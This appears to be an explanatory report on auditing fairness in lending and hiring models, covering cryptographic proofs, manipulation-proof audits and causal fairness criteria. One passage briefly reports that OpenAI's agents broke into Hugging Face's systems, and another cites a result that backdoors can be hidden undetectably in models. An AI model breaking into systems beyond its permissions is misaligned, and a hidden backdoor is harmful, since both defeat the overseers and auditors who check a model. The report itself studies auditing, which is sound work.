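The word counts also seem to come from a very small sample. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, as it would be in a sample of about 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, the samples were about 2,400 words for Hispanic patients, 13,000 for Black patients and 89,000 for white patients. Of the 17 listed findings, 13 contradict the counts, but 7 of those 13 would agree with them if a single word had appeared once more or once less. For example, these estimates imply that "agitated" appeared six times in the notes of Black patients. If it had appeared five times, it would have been rarer in their notes than in those of white patients, and two of the contradictions would have become agreements.

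Even accurate counts would leave two problems. First, Soetan took each patient's race from hospital admission records, but the model was trained on the text of the notes, not those records, so it could connect "refused" with Black patients only if the notes mentioned race or something related to it. Second, Alsentzer and colleagues started from BioBERT, a model that other researchers had trained on biomedical articles. Soetan did not check those articles, so an association missing from the hospital's notes could have come from them.

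A few of the contradictions between word counts and the model's associations are better supported. For example, "requested" was almost twice as common in the sampled notes of Black patients as in those of white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for both Black men and Black women. So the study gives some reason to doubt that word counts predict a model's associations, but it can't establish that the model created the bias itself.

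### Very large text collections

An auditor can question the label in a spreadsheet of past loans, but the text used to train a large language model has no such label, and there is far too much of it to read. Developers usually don't publish its composition in detail, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), although EU law requires summaries for general-purpose models.

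An auditor who does get the text can still count what is in it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared a small corpus, meant to resemble what children hear and read, with the one used to train the language model BERT, and found a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences in the smaller corpus. Counts like these can correct a developer's assumptions about a corpus. Developers can also choose safer sources from the start. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch corpus that leaves out Reddit and general web crawls, but it presents less bias as a hope, which a test of the finished model would have to confirm.

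Tracing a particular behaviour to its source is much harder. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data is public. They studied harmless habits, such as always answering "Monarch" when asked to choose a random butterfly. For 1,590 of these habits, they searched the 2.15 million examples used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They could trace only a small fraction to a specific example.

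The most persistent habits mostly came from training before fine-tuning. Vo and colleagues called a habit deep if the model kept giving the same answer when they put the question in different everyday situations. Deep habits affected 9.8% of questions before fine-tuning and 10.8% after it, while habits that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 25.0%. If racial or gender bias behaves similarly, an auditor who receives only the fine-tuning data will miss the source of the most persistent biases, which would be the original training text. That text is larger, and developers are less likely to share it.

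A data audit is more practical when a company adapts a language model to a particular decision. If a lender fine-tunes one on 50,000 past loan files, an auditor can ask what the label measures, compare the applicants with the local population and find out who made the original decisions. She would still need to test the finished model, because it may also have learned about race from text the lender has never seen.

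## How does an auditor know that the audited model is the one in use?

An audit result applies only to the model and data that the auditor received. If a lender gives the auditor a model with a parity gap of 2 points and installs an update a week later, the result was correct for the old model but no longer describes how the lender treats applicants. This can happen without intent to deceive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

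If the lender shows the auditor its weights, the auditor can compute a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and someone with access to the lender's servers can recompute it later. Any change to the weights would almost certainly change the hash. But lenders usually want to keep their weights secret, so the auditor needs another way to link the audited model to the one making decisions.

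### Proving fairness without revealing the weights

A cryptographic commitment is a little like a sealed envelope. The company combines its weights W with a random number r and publishes the result:

c = Commit(W; r)

Nobody can work out W from c, and the company can't later find different weights that match the same c. The commitment alone doesn't show that the model is fair, so the company adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a statement about W is true without revealing anything else about W. If the statement is false, the company has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

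Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system of this kind for small neural networks:

1. The company publishes c before it starts using the model.
2. An applicant submits her details.
3. The company calculates a distance ε. Everyone whose other features are within ε of hers should get the same decision as she does, whatever their race or sex.
4. The company sends her the decision, ε, and a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the weights behind c.
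5. She checks the proof against c. If all applicants check against the same c, the company must be using the same model for all of them.

For step 3, the company fixes the protected attribute at one of its values. The network divides the possible inputs into regions, and its output is linear within each region. The company starts in the applicant's region and crosses into neighbouring ones, nearest boundary first, until it reaches a point where the decision changes. It repeats this for every value of the attribute and reports the smallest distance from the applicant to such a point, or a slightly lower figure that is easier to prove. The proof confirms the starting region, the distances, the borders between regions, the order of the search and the point where the search stopped.

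An auditor should also ask the company to prove that the applicant would get the same decision under every value of the attribute, because the published outline of the algorithm doesn't list this check. Suppose the earlier lender, with the score w·x + 0.3A and a cut-off of 2, uses a single feature x with a weight of 1. An applicant with x = 1.8 is refused if A is 0 and approved if A is 1, so she should get no certificate. But she is 0.2 from the cut-off in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the two separate searches would give her a distance of 0.1.

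The weights stay secret, but the network's layout is public and the proof reveals how many boundaries the search crossed. On a German credit dataset, a proof took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 kilobytes. The networks had at most ten hidden neurons. Each proof covers only people similar to one applicant, so the lender that decides on postcode alone could issue valid certificates despite its 90-point parity gap.

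#### Larger networks

PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private*, handles much larger networks. The company calculates limits on the network's outputs in the ordinary way and proves only that these limits are valid, which takes far less work than proving every step used to find them. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, this took under six minutes, and checking the proof took 10 to 14 seconds.

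However, that network recognised handwritten digits, and the proof showed that small changes to an image would not change the answer. The only network tested for fairness had ten hidden neurons, and PANDA took about half as long as FairProof to produce a proof for it. The proofs also apply to a version of the model with rounded numbers. The timings come from a simpler implementation without the zero-knowledge feature, which, according to the paper, should add only a small constant factor.

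Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, tried to prove a limit on the gap between groups from the weights and a few population statistics. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a score between 0 and 1, the limit is

gap ≤ 0.25 × |w·δ| + 0.5 × (|w|·m)

Here δ lists the difference between the groups' averages for each feature, and m lists how far anyone's value can be from their group's average. The gap is in average scores, not approval rates. A similar layer-by-layer calculation applies to neural networks. The company can produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

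The limits are too loose to guarantee anything. A gap can't exceed 1, but every limit that Zhang and colleagues report for their trained models is above 1. For one neural network trained on income data, the measured gap was 0.138 and the limit was 98. The researchers suggest using the limit as a relative score for models with the same layout, but this works unevenly. Two other networks trained on the same data had gaps of 0.095 and 0.007, but their limits were almost the same, at 57 and 55.

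#### Linking the proof to real decisions

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, address the question of which model is in use most directly. Their system has three phases:

1. The company commits to its model and a test dataset, and proves that the parity gap on that dataset is below a public threshold.
2. Each applicant exchanges signed messages with the company and sends the auditor a hash of her application and the decision. The hash reveals neither.
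3. The company later commits to its full record of applications and decisions. It proves that the gap in this record is below the threshold, and the auditor checks a random selection of entries against the hashes and the committed model.

The number of entries to check hardly grows with the number of applicants. According to Zhang and colleagues, Franzese and colleagues reduced the number of checks from a million to 7,600. If one entry in a thousand were false, an auditor who checked 7,600 at random would have about a 99.95% chance of finding at least one false entry. At that rate, a million applicants would include a thousand false decisions, which could change the measured gap between two equal-sized groups by at most 0.2 percentage points.

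| System | What the proof covers | Largest network tested | Company's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | People similar to one applicant | About 130 parameters | About 1 to 4 minutes per applicant |
| PANDA | Inputs close to one given input | 2.9 million parameters | Under 6 minutes per input |
| FairZK | A loose limit on the gap in average scores | 47 million parameters | Under 6 minutes per model |
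| OATH | The gap among real applicants | 42.5 million parameters | 0.2 seconds per decision, plus up to 10 seconds per decision in the later audit |

OATH comes closest to what a regulator would want, but its definition of fairness conflicts with FairProof's. To close the gap between groups, the company gives each group its own cut-off, which violates the narrow version of individual fairness.

#### What the auditor still has to trust

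OATH assumes that the company, the auditor and the applicants don't collude, and that the applicants are real people who describe themselves truthfully. Applicants also have to send in their hashes. None of these proofs covers steps outside the model, such as a filter that removes applications before they reach the model or an employee who overrules the result.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that a proof about a fixed dataset may not hold for new people if the company knew the data in advance. Of nine recent schemes they examined, six were at least partly exposed to this problem. To prevent it, the company first commits to its model. The auditor then draws fresh data, independent of the model and its training data, and doesn't reuse them in later audits.

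Giving the auditor the weights wouldn't remove all doubt either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even an auditor with full access to some kinds of model can't rule out every hidden behaviour.

### Audits that allow for a change of model

An auditor who has neither the weights nor a commitment can still ask how wrong her estimate could become if the company changed its model but kept every answer it gave her. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if it limits this error. Let H be the set of models the company might use, and V the models in H that agree with all the answers so far. The auditor's estimate e must satisfy

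|gap(h) − e| ≤ ε, for every h in V.

Suppose she knows that a lender approves everyone above some income, and that the cut-off is one of 100 possible values. By asking about the middle value and halving the range each time, she finds the cut-off in seven queries. Every model in V then makes the same decisions, so a change within H that preserves her answers can't affect the gap. (She also needs to know the incomes in each group, and Yan and Zhang assume that she does.)

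Random sampling gives no such guarantee when H is unrestricted. If the auditor queries half of group 1, the company could later change its decisions for the other half and move the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

The best strategy is to ask the question whose least helpful answer leaves the fewest further questions. Yan and Zhang define the number of queries this takes as

Cost(V) = 0, if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε

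Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V with answer y to question x), otherwise.

Computing this is impractical for realistic sets of models, so they also give a randomised method that needs more queries only by logarithmic factors.

#### How much could the gap still grow?

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated what remains possible if H includes every conceivable model. They summarise an earlier result that no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling when the class of models is flexible enough. Their own result is that, after an audit of B people, the gap could still grow by at least

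(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed, meaning those refused in the favoured group and those approved in the other.

In the lending table near the start of this report, the lender refuses 36 of the 100 people in group 0 and approves 42 of the 100 in group 1, so N is 78. After an audit of 50 people, the gap could still grow by 28 points, from 22 to 50. This assumes the auditor picks the 50 most useful people, although she can't know who they are before she sees the decisions. With 100,000 people in each group and the same approval rates, the gap could still grow by 77 points after an audit of 1,000 people.

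The risk is much smaller if the auditor knows what type of model the company uses. In tests on the COMPAS data with logistic regression, Verma and colleagues found that the gap could grow only slightly once the audit included more than about 50 people. They searched for the most biased model that matched the audit answers, but they may have missed more biased ones.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, studied how many queries an auditor needs when there are several groups. Each query compares people from different groups, and the number required is at most proportional to

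(D + log(4/δ)) / ε

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and D measures how varied the models' comparisons between groups can be. Halving the margin of error ε therefore roughly doubles the number of queries, whereas it quadruples the number for random sampling. The saving is large for simple models but can disappear for flexible ones, because D can be very large. For a sufficiently rich class of models, any method needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/ε. Ajarra and Basu extend their method to cases where the company falsifies some answers, provided that each answer is more likely to be true than false. The auditor then needs extra queries.

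#### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to make false answers easier to catch:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases.
2. The company records its model's decision on every case and commits to the list.
3. The auditor retrieves the decisions on a random selection, using encrypted requests that don't reveal which cases she chose.
4. She compares some of these decisions with answers she obtained independently, for example through the company's public service.

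The fourth step connects the audit to the system in use. If the company falsified 3% of its answers, checking 20 independent answers would have a 46% chance of revealing at least one false one, and checking 50 would have a 78% chance. Hidden layers can also help expose false answers, but only if the company provides them. The encryption adds little delay, since retrieving one answer from a list of about a million yes-or-no decisions takes around a millisecond.

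In simulations on three datasets, hiding the selection often roughly doubled the chance of detection. This may overstate the benefit, because the calculation uses a number of false answers that is enough to pass the audit, not the smallest such number. For race in the COMPAS data, a normal approximation suggests that the company would have to falsify about 1.2 times the share of answers it would in an open audit, rather than twice the share. The number of independent answers matters more, so an auditor should collect as many as she can.

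### What access do auditors get in practice?

New York City's hiring law requires very little access. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. If a hiring tool selected 42% of one group and 64% of another, matching the lender's approval rates in the table, the ratio would be 0.66. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which Yan and Zhang cite, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

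The auditor can calculate the ratio from past decisions without seeing the model. If those decisions come from the employer's own use of the tool, the audit is tied directly to real cases, which an audit of the weights may not be. But the city's rules also let an employer that has never used the tool rely on other employers' data. The ratio then reflects how the tool treated those employers' applicants, possibly with different settings.

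The EU AI Act gives the national authorities that enforce it much more access. They can get full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system, as far as their work requires it. Hiring and credit scoring systems count as high-risk. The authorities can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Source code doesn't necessarily include the weights, as the Rotterdam case showed.

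The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to hiring and credit.

Some developers of large language models have voluntarily given outsiders closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

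It is unclear whether either arrangement covers fairness. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, was about catastrophic harm from misaligned models, not discrimination in lending or hiring.

Working on a company's premises doesn't guarantee auditors access to the relevant model either. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation at OpenAI after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

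Even an assessor who did test a developer's model for discrimination would not be testing a bank's lending system. In the hiring experiments described earlier, details in an employer's prompt could bring out bias that simple tests had missed. The assessor would therefore need the bank's own prompt and settings, and a way to confirm that the bank was still using them.

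## Can any audit establish fairness without causal assumptions?

Even with the deployed model's weights, its training data and a faithful explanation of every decision, an auditor can't answer some questions about discrimination, because the answers depend on how applicants came to have the features the model uses.

An invented university uses a model to choose among applicants to two departments. The model draws lots, admitting 30% of the people who apply to history and 60% of those who apply to physics, and it ignores sex. Equal numbers of women and men apply. History attracts 80% of the women and 40% of the men, so the admission rates are

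women: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%

men: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%

The gap in admission rates between men and women is 12 percentage points. One possibility is that sex influences the choice of department at this university, perhaps because schools steer girls away from physics. In that case, if the women had been men, only 40% of them would have chosen history, and their admission rate would have been 48%. The total effect of sex on admission would then be 12 points, the same as the gap.

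In another story, sex and department share a common cause. Schools in the north of the country teach no physics, so everyone from the north applies to history and everyone from the south applies to physics. For unrelated reasons, 80% of the women who apply come from the north, but only 40% of the men. If one of these women had been a man, she would still have grown up in the same region and applied to the same department. The total effect of sex is zero. (A common cause is easier to imagine for race, which often goes with where a family lives, but the arithmetic is the same.)

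If the university doesn't record regions, its data and the model's weights are identical in the two stories. The explanation "you applied to history, which admits 30%" is true and complete in both. Recording the region would help, but the auditor would still have to assume that she hadn't missed another common cause.

### Dividing up the gap

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, split a gap like this into three parts. Let A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men. Ŷ(a) is the decision a person would get if their sex were a, with all the consequences followed through. W(a) stands for the features they would then have, such as their choice of department. Ŷ(a, W(a′)) is the decision if the model received sex a together with the features that go with a′. Then

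direct effect = P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

indirect effect = P(Ŷ(1) = 1) − P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1)

spurious effect = [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1)] − [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, and adding the spurious effect gives the gap. (Plečko and Bareinboim give the indirect effect the opposite sign and subtract it.) The spurious effect comes from the difference between observing someone's sex and setting it. In the common-cause story, 42% of applicants would get in whether everyone were a man or everyone were a woman. The observed rates are 48% for men and 36% for women, which are 6 points above and 6 points below 42%, so the spurious effect is 6 − (−6) = 12 points.

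The table adds a university that ignores departments and simply admits 36% of women and 48% of men.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex influences department | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Common cause | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Model uses sex alone | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

An auditor can easily identify the university in the last row by reading the weights, submitting two applications that differ only in sex, or comparing women and men within each department. Plečko and Bareinboim's own example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, is also one of these easier cases. Women had a lower admission rate overall, but not within most departments. Plečko and Bareinboim put the gap at 14 points and describe two universities that would produce it. At one, men are 20 points more likely to choose a department whose admission rate is 70 points higher (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). The other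 adds 14 points to every man's chances. A court that knew only the overall gap couldn't tell the two universities apart. Access to the model would distinguish them, but it wouldn't show whether sex influenced the choice of department.

(The size of the Berkeley gap depends on the data. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, give university-wide rates of 44% for men and 35% for women. The 14-point figure probably comes from a widely used dataset that covers only the six largest departments.)

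For a model's decisions, the direct effect of sex is the only part an auditor can find without a theory of society. She can take the women who applied, change only their recorded sex, rerun the model and average the change in its decisions. She keeps their other features as they are, so she doesn't have to guess what those would have been. The average is the direct effect for women, and she can do the same for men.

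Without a model to rerun, even the direct effect is uncertain. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analyses US census data in which women are about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income. It attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect of sex, "under the adopted causal assumptions". But "direct" means that the effect doesn't pass through any of the recorded features. If sex affects income through something the census didn't record, such as an interrupted career, that part of the effect counts as direct. An auditor who reruns a model doesn't have this problem, because the list of the model's inputs is complete.

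An average effect, like a SHAP attribution, can be zero because opposite effects cancel. Effects for narrower groups or individuals would reveal this, but *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that these finer-grained effects are more likely to need assumptions beyond the data.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. As Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) write it in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, the requirement is, in this report's notation,

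P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = a), for every x, a and a′.

Among people who now have the same features and the same sex, the share admitted must equal the share that would have been admitted had their sex been different. The university's model meets this requirement in the common-cause story but violates it if sex influences the choice of department.

Counterfactual fairness can conflict with the narrow version of individual fairness, which requires the same decision whenever only A changes. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) consider an employer that hires on an interview score. To use invented numbers, suppose interviewers give men one point more than women of the same ability, and the employer hires anyone who scores at least 7. A woman whose ability is 6 scores 6 and isn't hired, but as a man she would have scored 7 and been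 hired. A model that subtracts a point from every man's score removes this effect and is counterfactually fair.

But that model takes sex as an input and gives different decisions to a man and a woman with the same interview score. The kind of verifier described earlier would report this pair as unfair. The correction could remove discrimination or introduce it, depending on why men score higher. If the men in this applicant pool have more experience, for reasons unrelated to their sex, the subtraction puts them at a disadvantage for being men. The weights show the exact subtraction but contain no information about the interviewers.

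Counterfactual fairness alone is also weak evidence that a decision procedure is good. Dutta and colleagues point out that a company that hires by tossing a coin satisfies it.

### What no statistical criterion can decide

The university's data could not distinguish the two stories because the region was missing. Hardt and colleagues give a lending example in which even detailed features don't help. In their example, 88% of group A = 1 and 12% of group A = −1 repay their loans.

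At one bank, a record of financial activity, X₂, reflects whether someone repays and is otherwise unrelated to race. The most accurate score is X₂ + A, where A is race coded as +1 or −1, so the bank adds or subtracts a point because of race. At the other bank, race affects wealth, X₃, and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying. The most accurate score there is X₃, so this bank looks only at wealth, while the first appears to be profiling people by race.

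Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that race, repayment and score have the same joint distribution at the two banks. Any test that uses only those three things, including demographic parity and equalized odds, therefore gives the same result for both. Access to the features doesn't help much either, because a single dataset could contain all of them, with X₃ always equal to X₂ + A. An auditor with the weights could see which formula a bank uses, but the bank could switch to the other without changing any decisions. To say that one formula uses race and the other uses wealth, the auditor has to know what the features mean and what causes them.

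Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, generalized this example in a theorem. They call a feature "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Some people would call the choice of department resolving. A model shows unresolved discrimination if the protected attribute influences its decisions along some path that doesn't pass through a resolving feature. They proved that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features and the true outcome can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination is present in either the most accurate predictor or the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds. This holds even if the auditor knows the full distribution and has already decided which features are resolving.

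A significant limitation of the theorem is that the two banks look alike only because several quantities match exactly. If the auditor assumes that such coincidences don't happen, the data can sometimes reveal the causal structure. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that these coincidences are not so strange in this setting, because people who design predictors often tune them so that two influences cancel. The university example doesn't need any such coincidence.

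The auditor can also avoid the causal question if the model doesn't receive the protected attribute and she accepts every one of its inputs as resolving. Any influence of the attribute on the decision then has to pass through an input she accepts, so the model can't show unresolved discrimination. Someone who regards the choice of department as a legitimate basis for admission can clear the university in both stories after reading the model. She has replaced a causal assumption with a moral judgement about the inputs, and people may well disagree with it.

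Dutta and colleagues tried to measure the part of a disparity that the acceptable features don't explain. They listed six properties that such a measure should have:

1. It is zero if the protected attribute has no causal influence on the decision.
2. It is above zero if the decisions reveal something about the protected attribute that the acceptable features don't.
3. It detects disparities that cancel out in the overall rates. Their example is a job advert that a company shows to men with good coding skills and women with poor ones, so that women and men see it equally often.
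4. It equals the whole disparity if no features are acceptable.
5. It never rises when more features become acceptable.
6. It is zero if all features are acceptable.

They proved that no measure based only on the distribution of the data can have all six properties, though one that uses the true causal model can. The result depends on which properties are required, and dropping one or two leaves more options. One of their statistical measures has all but the third and fourth. An auditor could use it if she remembered that a score of zero doesn't rule out an arrangement like the job advert.

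### What the model's internals supply

A causal description of the whole process would contain one equation for each step. Some would describe how race or sex affects schooling, income or choice of department, and the last would describe how the model turns these features into a decision. The auditor has access to the model, so she can test causal claims about it by changing any input, weight or activation and rerunning it. She can't run experiments like this on the earlier steps, such as the effect of race on schooling.

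A simplified version of an example by Kilbertus and colleagues shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. A hiring model gives each applicant the score

R = v × P + 2 × X

P is 1 if the applicant has a name common among Black Americans and 0 otherwise. X is a rating from a previous manager. The model's weight on P is v, and its weight on X is 2. Suppose having such a name changes the manager's rating by β points. Then the overall effect of the name on the score is v + 2β.

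| Weight on the name, v | Result of a name swap | Overall effect if β = −0.5 | Overall effect if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A name swap changes P on the application but not the rating, so it measures v. The test gets both models right if managers are fair, but if they mark people down for their names, it passes the model that carries the managers' bias forward and fails the one that corrects it. The auditor can read v and the 2 from the weights, but not β, which depends on how managers rate people. To learn β, she would need something like an experiment in which managers rate the same work under different names.

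Kilbertus and colleagues say that a model shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of the model's decisions. In this example, that means v + 2β = 0. A model that ignores the name meets this condition only if the name has no effect on the other features.

Name swaps and steering also assume that the name, or the direction in the activations, represents race and not something else, such as class. Both hold the rest of the application fixed, so neither measures any influence race has had on the applicant's schooling or income.

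### Working with partial knowledge

An auditor who doesn't know the causal story can still work out how much it matters. At the university, she knows that 80% of the women chose history, but not how many of those women would have chosen it as men. That share could be anything from 0 to 100%. The same goes for what the men would have chosen as women. She can therefore reason as follows:

1. If everyone were a woman, the share choosing history would be ½ × 80% plus something between 0 and 50%, which makes 40% to 90%.
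2. If everyone were a man, it would be ½ × 40% plus something between 0 and 50%, which makes 20% to 70%.
3. The first share minus the second is therefore between −30 and 70 points.
4. Choosing history instead of physics lowers the chance of admission by 30 points. The total effect of being a man is therefore between −9 and 21 points.

The range is so wide that the effect could go in either direction. But without any knowledge of the model, the auditor would have to apply the same reasoning to the admission rates themselves, and the effect could be anything from −44 to 56 points. Knowing how the model treats departments, which she could learn from the weights or from enough queries, reduces the width of the range from 100 points to 30. If she also assumes that being a man never makes anyone more likely to choose history, the range shrinks to 0 to 21 points.

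Sensitivity analysis starts instead from a specific causal assumption and measures how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. If there is no common cause, the women would have behaved exactly as the actual men did had they been men, and vice versa, so the effect is 12 points. If the true shares could differ from those implied by this assumption by up to 10 points in each group, the effect is between 9 and 15 points. For a common cause to explain the whole gap, the shares would have to differ by 40 points. An expert on school-leavers might be able to say whether a difference that large is plausible, even if she couldn't give an exact figure.

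Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, developed tools that do this for more realistic models. A developer builds a classifier that would be counterfactually fair if an assumed causal diagram were correct, and the tools calculate how unfair it could be if there are unmeasured common causes of a given strength. Kilbertus applied them to data on law students and to a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

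#### Bounds for COMPAS

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, used ProPublica's data to calculate ranges for the COMPAS risk score. Their method finds causal diagrams that fit the data, discards those that conflict with background knowledge, and then samples many complete causal models that fit the diagram and the data. It reports the range that contains 95% of the sampled effects. The search is manageable because a limited number of values is enough to represent any hidden cause. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough.

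Men were 6.3 percentage points more likely than women to get a score above 5 out of 10. The part of this gap that runs through charges and prior offences was between −2.0 and 16.6 points, and the spurious part was between −12.8 and 15.2. An auditor therefore can't tell from these data whether sex raises men's scores through charges and prior offences or slightly lowers them.

The direct effect of being under 30 rather than over 30 was between 3 and 45 points. Someone who had the formula could narrow that range.

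The result for race depends almost entirely on the causal diagram, though it looks much more precise. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues' diagram has no path from race to the score, directly or through criminal history, so they classify the whole gap as spurious and conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Plečko and Bareinboim use a diagram of the same court data in which race can influence juvenile and prior offences. With that diagram, part of the gap could be an indirect effect of race, and COMPAS could fail to be counterfactually fair.

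Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect on an algorithm's output can still be unfair, especially when some of the variables behind it are unknown, so they don't treat their result as proof that the algorithm is fair. The hidden cause might be a person's zip code, for example, and learning that the disparity is spurious doesn't help a defendant who has a high score.

### Is changing someone's sex a meaningful idea?

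All of these definitions ask what would have happened if a person's sex or race had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this question rests on a mistaken idea of what sex is. A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to department treats sex as a trait that a person has independently of the effects it produces. It also assumes modularity, meaning that one can change any arrow without changing the others. But in their view, a society's expectation that women study some subjects and not others is part of what it means to be a woman in that society. Removing all such social facts would leave only a physical difference with no more social meaning than the size of someone's feet, and discrimination would no longer be a special kind of wrong.

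If they are right, dividing the effects of sex into direct and indirect ones has no clear meaning, because there is no sex "on its own" that could have such effects. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, which people could use to debate whether a practice treats members of that category unfairly.

Defenders of causal criteria have several replies. Plečko and Bareinboim say that nobody intends to set anyone's sex, but that the effects have an exact meaning once someone has specified a causal model. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that such a model describes anything real. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a more practical reply, which is to study a change in how a decision-maker perceives someone's race, for instance by changing the name on an application. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly suggest intervening on proxies such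 as names. These last two replies work well for the direct effect but not for the indirect effect, because changing the name on an application doesn't change the applicant's schooling.

An auditor of a model is in a better position than a sociologist here because the field marked "sex" in a lender's database is a number she can change. She can claim that changing it alters 3% of decisions without settling what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies when she describes that result as the effect of being a woman.

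### What happens if a developer enforces these criteria?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different problem, using the example of a college that has limited places and cares about how many of its students graduate and how diverse they are. Race influences applicants' educational opportunities, which influence their preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and test scores. They proved that, in this example, a counterfactually fair college has to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score.

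The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. No one in that group has a higher chance, so the average can equal hers only if all the people she might have been have exactly her chance. Everyone in her own group might have been one of those people, so they must have the same chance too.

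The argument requires that changing an applicant's race could turn any test score into any other. If race instead shifted every score by the same amount, the college could use a different cut-off for each group, as in the interview example above. Nilforoshan and colleagues think a uniform shift would be rare in practice.

They also proved a broader result for several causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness. For almost every possible population, under fairly mild conditions, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria has a feasible alternative that would be preferred by everyone who values graduation and either values diversity or is neutral about it. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college could have had more graduates and a more diverse class by dropping the criterion, so the criterion could harm the group it was meant to protect.

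This is a serious objection to requiring counterfactual fairness by law, but a weaker objection to measuring it. An auditor can report that sex has a total effect of 12 points without demanding that the university reduce it to zero. The problem is not specific to causal criteria, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for the non-causal criterion of equalized odds. The result also applies only to people who judge a policy by its number of graduates and its diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission might accept fewer graduates to prevent it.

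### Claims that need no causal story about race or sex

Many of the claims in earlier sections don't depend on how the protected attribute shapes people's lives.

| Claim | What the auditor needs | Assumption about how A shapes the features |
|---|---|---|
| The parity gap among past applicants was 12 points | Decisions and group labels | None |
| The gap among future applicants is below 15 points | A random sample of them | None |
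| Changing only A never changes a decision | The weights and the permitted inputs | None |
| A step in the model tracks A and affects decisions | The model and data on applicants | None |
| The gap exists because of applicants' sex | A causal model of applicants | Yes |
| The model is counterfactually fair | A causal model of applicants | Yes, with rare exceptions |

The main exception in the last row is a model that ignores every feature that A might influence, such as a lottery.

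Equalized odds is harder to classify, because whether a refused applicant would have repaid is also a causal question, though about the effect of the loan rather than of race. A lender could answer it by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, whereas no experiment could randomly assign their race.

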